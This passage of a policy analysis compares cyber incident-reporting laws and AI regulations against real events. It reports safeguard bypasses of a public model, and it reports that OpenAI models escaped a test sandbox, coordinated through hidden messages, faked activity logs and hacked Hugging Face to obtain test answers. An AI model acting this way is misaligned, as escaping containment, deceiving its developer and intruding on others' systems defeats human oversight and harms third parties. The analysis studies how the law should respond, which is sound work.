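The sharing law is voluntary, whereas the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was meant to require companies to report attacks to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, sharing passes warnings continually among many organisations and may prevent an incident, while reporting sends information one way after an incident.

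The idea of a national reporting law predated both events. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress had created to design a cyber strategy, included one among the more than 80 recommendations in its March 2020 report. gabsherm uses CIRCIA as an example of a law drawn heavily from older proposals. That is right about the idea but less so about the details, because the commission left the deadline open. A Senate bill of July 2021 would have given companies 24 hours to report. After industry objections, Congress settled on 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment.

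Congress left the incident-reporting bill out of the defence act of December 2021. It passed the bill in March 2022 as part of a spending bill, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and officials began to warn of Russian cyberattacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the war among the concerns behind the law.

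CIRCIA would have prevented none of these attacks. Nobody could have reported the SolarWinds intrusion while the attackers were still hidden, but once FireEye raised the alarm, a reporting duty would have shown officials much sooner which other companies the attackers had entered. Colonial told the FBI about its attack the same day but did not contact the cyber agency CISA, whose acting head told senators he doubted the company would have done so without the FBI. CIRCIA addresses that gap by sending reports to CISA, and its ransom provision would apply to the $4.4 million that Colonial paid. The law is therefore useful almost entirely for revealing attacks, and how well it does that depends on who must report and which incidents count.

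Congress answered both questions only in outline. The law confined the duty to critical infrastructure sectors and listed minimum criteria for a substantial incident, and it left CISA to fill in the details. It required a proposed rule within two years and a final one 18 months after that. CISA published its proposal in April 2024. An incident would count if it caused:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system;
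- a serious effect on the safety of operations;
- a disruption of business or industrial activity;
- unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud company or a compromised software update.

These tests closely follow the criteria in the statute. The supplier test clearly reflects SolarWinds, so Congress had itself adapted the older idea of a reporting law to a recent event. The difficulties are the word "substantial" and the number of organisations affected. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 of them and bring in more than 200,000 reports by 2033. Business groups and some of the legislators who had written the law objected that this was too many. If analysts receive thousands of reports on minor faults, they may overlook an important one. But if the definition is too narrow, companies may decide that they need not report an intrusion with no visible damage, which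 is how SolarWinds first appeared.

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule, and a Homeland Security shutdown delayed the work further. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and that its scope was still publicly unsettled. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). In the meantime, CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its reporting form.

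Nobody can calculate the harm done by the years of waiting, because the missing reports would have been the evidence. In February 2024 ransomware stopped Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and pharmacies and hospitals struggled for weeks to get paid. CIRCIA was nearly two years old but still imposed no reporting duty on the company. California and Illinois avoided this delay by defining a critical safety incident in their AI statutes. A statutory definition takes effect sooner but is harder to revise.

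Other agencies have added their own incident-reporting requirements while CISA's rule has been delayed, making it harder for CISA to fit its rule to theirs. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single attack on a utility can require several reports to federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the national cyber director said officials had given much attention to fitting the rule to existing requirements.

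### The pipeline directives and their rewriting

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for securing American pipelines. For years it issued only voluntary guidelines and had a small staff to promote them, and Colonial had put off a voluntary review of its defences. Three weeks after the attack on Colonial, the TSA used its emergency powers to issue a directive requiring about 100 operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the old guidelines.

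A further directive in July 2021 required specific security measures. The directives fit the Colonial attack closely on the four questions. They cover pipeline companies, apply while the pipelines are running, and address this kind of incident. Stronger rules on passwords and remote access would probably have kept the attackers out of the account they used. Separating business computers from those that control the pumps might have let Colonial keep the fuel moving, since the attackers had locked only the business computers and Colonial itself shut down the pipeline.

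But the measures did not suit pipeline equipment. The July directive set detailed steps and deadlines, many of them taken from ordinary office computing. An office can install a software patch overnight and restart its computers in the morning, but an operator may have to stop the flow of fuel to restart a pipeline controller. Some controllers are too old to accept a modern patch or login check. Companies therefore asked the TSA to approve many exceptions, which its small staff had to examine one at a time. The four questions do not detect this kind of mismatch because they compare a measure with the event, not with the equipment it applies to.

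The TSA rewrote the rules within a year. In May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. In July it replaced most of the detailed steps with four results that each operator must achieve:

- keep the pipeline's control systems able to run safely if the business network fails, and the reverse;
- control who can get into critical systems;
- monitor those systems and detect intrusions;
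- patch them in time, giving priority to the most serious risks.

Each operator must now write a plan for reaching these results, get the TSA to approve it, and test it. The first result is drawn directly from the Colonial attack, so the revision fits both the event and the equipment better. It also made the regulator's job harder, because judging whether a plan is good enough is much more difficult than checking whether a company changed a password by a certain date.

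Companies that had criticised the first version largely welcomed the second, but nobody has shown that the second made pipelines safer. Attacks that stop a pipeline are so rare that several years without one would be likely under either version. The TSA renewed the directive in 2023 and 2024, and in November 2024 proposed a permanent rule to replace it.

### Why the pipeline rules improved and others decayed

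Both the pipeline directives and the sharing law had expiry dates, but only the directives improved. The TSA issued the directives for a year at a time, so the officials who had heard a year of complaints also decided what to renew. Nobody outside the administration could block renewal to win concessions on another issue. Renewing the sharing law required a vote of Congress, where one committee chairman could use the deadline to bargain over social media. A sunset clause seems to help when the people who must renew a measure also deal with its faults.

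Compulsion also mattered because it produced feedback. Pipeline companies that disliked the July 2021 directive had to comply or object, and the TSA learned from their objections exactly which steps did not work. But organisations that found the government's indicators useless could just disconnect. About 200 disconnected between 2020 and 2024, and officials learned little about why. When the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, 7% answered.

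Political support explains which measures survive, but not which ones work. The sharing law has the backing of 35 business groups and has survived, though with only a third of its former participants. The review board produced one of the most useful documents in these cases, but no company or agency depended on the board, so a general instruction about committees was enough to end it. Both outcomes match Béland and Howlett's account of how networks keep a policy tool alive. The freedom to rewrite a measure without Congress rescued the pipeline rules, but the board's end shows that the same freedom can just as easily end a measure.

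Unlike the pipeline rules, CIRCIA gave industry its say before the rule applied, through two years of drafting and then public comments, and the result may be a better definition. But the pipeline industry had a workable rule 14 months after the Colonial attack, even counting a bad first year, while CIRCIA still has none after more than five and a half years. This is partly a matter of scale. The TSA could correct its mistakes more easily because it was regulating about 100 companies and could telephone them. A mistake spread across 316,000 organisations would be much harder to undo, though CISA could have begun with the few hundred whose failure would do the most damage and widened the rule later.

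## AI rules from ChatGPT to June 2026

The cybersecurity measures followed damaging intrusions, but the first wave of AI rules followed a product launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the United States and the European Union were writing rules for the models behind it. The launch was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because nothing had gone wrong. It still opened a policy window, which officials used largely to advance measures that researchers and regulators had already prepared.

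### From scaling research to a legal line

The compute threshold grew out of research on scaling laws. In 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that a language model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Legislators who set a threshold also treat computation as a rough guide to danger. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call the resulting measure "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Its main attraction is that a developer can work out the figure before training starts, while tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until there is a model to test.

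*Frontier AI Regulation* offered 10^26 operations as an example of such a line in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number that October. The order, which also included the gene-synthesis screening, told the Commerce Department to require developers of models above the line to report their safety-test results and how they protected their model weights. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress had passed to mobilise industry for the Korean War. The order set a lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which suggests that its drafters were particularly concerned about biological risks.

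The order's general threshold had little chance to be tested. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote around the start of 2025 that no known model had crossed 10^26 operations, so that threshold had not yet made the duty apply to anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How the EU refitted a product-safety law

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, modeled on its rules for toys, machinery and medical devices. The maker of a system states its purpose, which determines its level of risk, and a high-risk product must pass an assessment before sale. This approach works for software that sorts job applications, but ChatGPT had no single purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model might have had to document training data it had never seen, while the company that trained the model had far fewer obligations.

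Some EU governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. The position that member states adopted in December 2022, days after the launch, already contained provisions on general-purpose AI from earlier drafts. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of large models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves and called for codes of conduct instead.

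The December 2023 compromise put general-purpose models in their own chapter. Every provider must document its model and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers may contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024.

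The old draft therefore fitted the new technology badly at first and better by the end. Unlike the Congress that passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks, the European institutions had an unfinished bill, a year to amend it and no emergency. The revision still left two systems, one based on a product's intended use and the other on the amount of computation used to train a model.

### What the number measures

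Meta's Llama 3.1, a model released in 2024, shows how the count works. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to adjust the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

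6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1's training run was almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 16,000 would finish that run in about ten weeks, and a cluster of 100,000 would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper.

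Better training methods, by contrast, can let capable models fall below the thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for this reducing the computation needed by up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might match a model that would have needed 2 × 10^26. The student would be below California's threshold, so a company that trained it on another developer's teacher would have no duties under the state's law, though the teacher's developer still would. The preamble to the EU Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that is usually much less than the computation used to train the teacher.

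A developer can also use the computation after training instead, by letting a model reason at length or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training computation. Efficiently training a model of about 90 billion parameters takes around 10^24 operations. A 1,000-token answer from it takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and one of the chips above could do a thousand times that in about eight minutes. On their estimate, the answer might then be as good as one from a model trained with 10^26 operations. No company could afford this for every question from millions of customers, but an attacker with one important question could. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

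Legislators have tried to close such gaps. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have covered a capable student model, but the developer would have had to predict the model's performance before training it. The final bill dropped this performance criterion.

The compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because the companies with the strongest models do train above it, but it is a much weaker guide to which models are dangerous. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead directs officials to set the threshold through classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed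 it. These tests measure something closer to the danger that worried the government, but a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

### Licensing without a statute

Licensing had unusual support at the start. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman called for licensing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would have had an independent body license companies developing models such as GPT-4 (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year.

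The hearing shows much of the reason Congress didn't follow through. Blumenthal opened it with a fake recording of his own voice, made with cloning software, and then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, impersonation and lost jobs, calling the last perhaps his biggest nightmare. Senator Durbin spoke about the abuse of children on social media. A licence for the largest models would do little about most of this, since voice cloning doesn't need a model on the scale of GPT-4 and a landlord can discriminate with far simpler software. The proposal fit Altman's concern about increasingly powerful models, but the senators came with many other concerns, much as the garbage can model predicts.

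IBM's Christina Montgomery offered a rival proposal that fit the senators' examples better. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan was not ready. Licensing would have needed a regulator with the staff to judge models and a test for whether they were safe, and neither existed. Developers who publish their models' weights also had reason to fear a licensing system that the largest companies could most easily satisfy.

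Later bills took up the licensing idea in weaker or narrower forms. IAPP reported that Senators Young and Cantwell planned to license the deployment of advanced models, but the bill they introduced in April 2024 relied on voluntary standards. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed barring companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Congress passed neither bill.

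By then licensing had lost its best-known supporter in the industry. Thezvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that Altman had reversed his position by his first major hearing of Trump's second term. The new administration wanted fewer rules for AI, and no disaster had weakened the measure's opponents as Enron had weakened the accountants. Licensing is the hardest of the five measures to pass without a crisis because it can stop a company from selling its product, which companies resist much more than a duty to publish documents.

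### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined most of the available measures. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it would have forbidden their release if they posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected to basing the rule on a model's cost and size without an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

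Newsom then convened a group of academics, who reported in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing, which the state senate had passed without opposition. In July he added safety rules based on the group's report. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the July text and the committee's proposed changes, which helps trace what was removed before Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

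| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 with committee changes | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None | $100 million | $500 million |
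| Official body | New Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, Attorney General enforces |

The July text of SB 53 also counted any theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. The final law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report the worst failures. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) quotes a member of the expert group describing the approach as "trust but verify", but the law requires no audits, which leaves most of the verifying to whistleblowers and the public.

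New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version drops the ban but keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's. Illinois also copied much of California's text in SB 315, but restored the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach, but the spring session, in which Illinois legislators pass most of their bills, had ended in May.

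The three laws weaken the claim that AI rules have to wait for a crisis. Legislators passed them in ordinary sessions, using a draft that a governor had rejected and experts had then reworked. But opponents kept their usual strength, and the California and New York laws lost the duties that could have stopped a release. Supporters of SB 1047 can say that this is why a crisis matters. Its critics can answer that the delay removed duties nobody yet knew how to enforce, because applying a ban on "unreasonable" risk requires a company and a court to agree on a probability that neither can measure. Both arguments are plausible. The audit requirement's return in Illinois suggests that a dropped provision can come back without a disaster.

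### Export controls in June 2026

The government used none of these laws when it first forced the withdrawal of a frontier model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit a flaw.

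*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. When it didn't, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model.

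Export law is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign buyers. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. An "is-informed" letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters mostly to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the letter cited powers over emerging technologies and over products that might reach foreign military intelligence. Gizmodo points out that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

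Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. The letter fit the crisis only in part. It went to the right company at the right stage, after release. But it did not restrict American users, and a criminal in Ohio could have used the bypass as easily as one in Moscow. It also covered Mythos 5, whose safeguards were not the ones the researchers had got past, and it locked out foreign staff who might have helped with the repair. The order stopped every possible misuse of the bypass only because Anthropic could not limit the shutdown to foreigners. If it had been able to, a large part of the risk would have remained.

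The government said it had acted reluctantly. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that a trusted partner had shown how to unlock the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

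Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of links to China. If that account is right, officials already wanted export controls, and the bypass gave them an occasion to impose them. It would also explain why the order dealt with foreigners when the reported fault was in the safeguards.

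Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model Anthropic tested on the same tasks, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. These tests deserve some caution because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom the company showed Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion, and more than 80 security leaders objected that the shutdown took a tool away from defenders while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. The government has published no assessment that answers these objections.

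For a day or two, acting before the facts were clear was still defensible, because officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and a serious bypass could have spread quickly. The case for the order weakened as evidence came in, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the legal authority to do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible on its face but doubted that remote use of a model is an "export". Mayer Brown lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside the export rules. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was not enough. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter targeted the models as a whole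 and never specified which of their outputs were controlled. The Cato Institute objected that if the danger were real, the government would have had to treat other companies' models the same way.

The sharpest complaint about procedure came from Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, who wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order had no published threshold, technical finding or means of appeal. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent process. Members of both parties questioned Kessler about the use of one-off measures instead of general rules.

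Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick's terms were that the company would look for security risks and deal with them, help to write standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right.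 Such a scale fits the June event far better than export law did, and officials could have used it on 12 June if it had existed.

The order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing and offered a voluntary scheme, in which a developer may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department was requiring a licence for two models. The disclaimer covered only that section of the order, so the department's letter did not breach it, but the letter changed what "voluntary" meant. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A person familiar with the episode had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn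 the letter. Because the controls are no longer in force, a court may never decide whether the power exists, and until one does, nothing prevents officials from using it again.

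## Existing AI reporting rules tested against real incidents

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, six months after it took effect and a month after the Fable 5 episode. OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. SB 53's drafters had worried about models escaping their developers' control, so this incident was much closer to the risk they had in mind than the Oklahoma City bombing was to plague. State officials still concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

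### The breach by its dates

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had found no sign of changes to the public models and datasets on its site, and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

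OpenAI (2026) reported five days later that the intruders were several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. The company had been measuring how well they could hack. To get a full measurement, it had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. They left the environment without being told to, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had now deactivated.

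OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the first signs back to May.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, a model leaves a message for other models on a shared internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some unauthorised internet access |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity causes the server to fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
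| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but the models regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | The models gain access to Hugging Face accounts and then to its internal systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the July failure did not grasp the importance of what the team had seen in May. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the models' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 copies of the models found the shared messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

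### The four reportable categories

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, though only California's law was in force that July. Three of the definition's four categories require harm that did not occur.

| Category | Facts of the breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has not reported a theft of weights | Not met |
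| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No deaths, and limited financial loss | Not met |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | The models acted against OpenAI's restrictions for days but injured nobody | Not met |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Arguable |

The breach resembled two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it fell far short of the definition's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The third category describes the event well, except that it requires someone to have died or been hurt.

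The dispute is therefore about the fourth category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examine each of that category's conditions and find them all uncertain.

The statute first requires that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the models had hidden anything, and on one reading they had only used every available means to finish a task. The evidence of deception is now stronger. Mission Local, in its account of the August investigation, reports that the models left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, and it is hard to see faking a log as anything but deception. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the European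 think tank cep, stresses that concealment was not the main problem, since some of the models' written reasoning openly recognised that their actions were illegitimate. But the statute doesn't require a model to be deceptive throughout, so a few false logs could be enough.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skill on a set task, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which a hacking test isn't designed to elicit.

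Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach cost little and hurt nobody, far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which suggests the company now thinks the danger is greater than it had believed.

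The statute sets no baseline for judging the increase. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a developer's models at 1 in 10,000 before an incident and 1 in 1,000 after it. Their estimate has risen tenfold but by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and someone applying the statute could reasonably use either figure to decide whether the increase is material.

Based on the evidence from August, the breach probably meets the first two conditions, but it is unclear whether it meets the third, so a company could decide in good faith not to report it. Arnold and Llerena complain more broadly that a developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies, without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

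### The state's answer and the objections

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, which would have little reason to cover an ordinary theft of OpenAI's payroll files, but it is a weaker justification for excluding a hack carried out by the developer's own model.

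Snow also testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so the testimony could not take account of the published evidence of faked logs. It was an official's view, not a court ruling, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

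State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, which he said could have triggered it in several ways. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, the stage at which OpenAI's trouble started. It is much less certain that the bill would have stopped the intrusion. An annual audit might have examined how the company isolated its tests, but it could easily have fallen in a month when nothing looked wrong. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now wants SB 53 strengthened.

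California would have learned little if it had required a report. The state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published far more, but it chose limits on that account. METR and Redwood Research agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The state has no comparable account of what managers knew in May, and SB 53's reporting form does not require that information.

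### The research exemption in the EU

Küsters argues that the EU's AI Act probably did not cover the breach either, for a different reason. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models with systemic risk that are already on the market. The main model in the breach was an unreleased prototype under internal evaluation, so the duty would not apply however much harm it did. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities usually happen before release, when the exemption applies.

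The case is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says copies of this model also took part and put some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. The reporting duty might apply if the model was already on the European market in July, although a developer could argue that an internal test is still research.

The event would then have to count as a "serious incident". The Act's definition, set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the answer could depend on whether the models took personal data. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data had been affected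 when it disclosed the breach. The European definition is broader than California's on this point, because a violation of rights can qualify without any injury.

### Why the American trigger depends on harm

The harm conditions came from negotiations in the summer of 2025, about ten months before the breach. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns since the committee last passed it. One change limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm.

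The analysis does not name the categories that changed. Theft of weights was one, because the July text counted it whether or not anyone was hurt. Loss of control was probably another, since the second category is harm by definition and the fourth still does not require harm. If loss of control did change, the earlier wording would probably have covered the OpenAI breach without any argument about deception. If only the weights category changed, the earlier wording might have missed the breach too.

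Another change mattered because the breach happened during internal use. The bill had required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models. The final version has them send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office must keep the summaries confidential. The law therefore still covers internal use, and under it OpenAI was expected to manage the risk of models circumventing oversight at that stage. However, the breach did not meet the law's trigger for reporting.

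The amendments appeared in print on 5 September, only six days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. At the hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes apiece (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, three more opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

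The legislature narrowed the definition despite knowing the risks. The committee's analysis described experiments in which models had evaded oversight, listed loss of control among the main dangers, and warned that the most serious risks might appear well before release. Legislators made the change in calm conditions, while opponents were at full strength. Crisis laws are usually criticized for fitting poorly because they were written in haste after an event, but this measure fitted poorly because legislators had weakened it before any such event occurred.

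New York then adopted the same weakness. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of its RAISE Act replaced an earlier definition of a safety incident, tied to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, with California's. Illinois also adopted California's definition.

Opponents of a broader definition could reasonably worry about a flood of trivial reports, as critics of the reporting rule for critical infrastructure did, and in 2025 nobody knew how many to expect. Anthropic has since provided a rough figure. Its witness at the August 2026 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), said that OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three cases in which a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet and the models entered the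 systems of real organisations as if these were part of the exercise.

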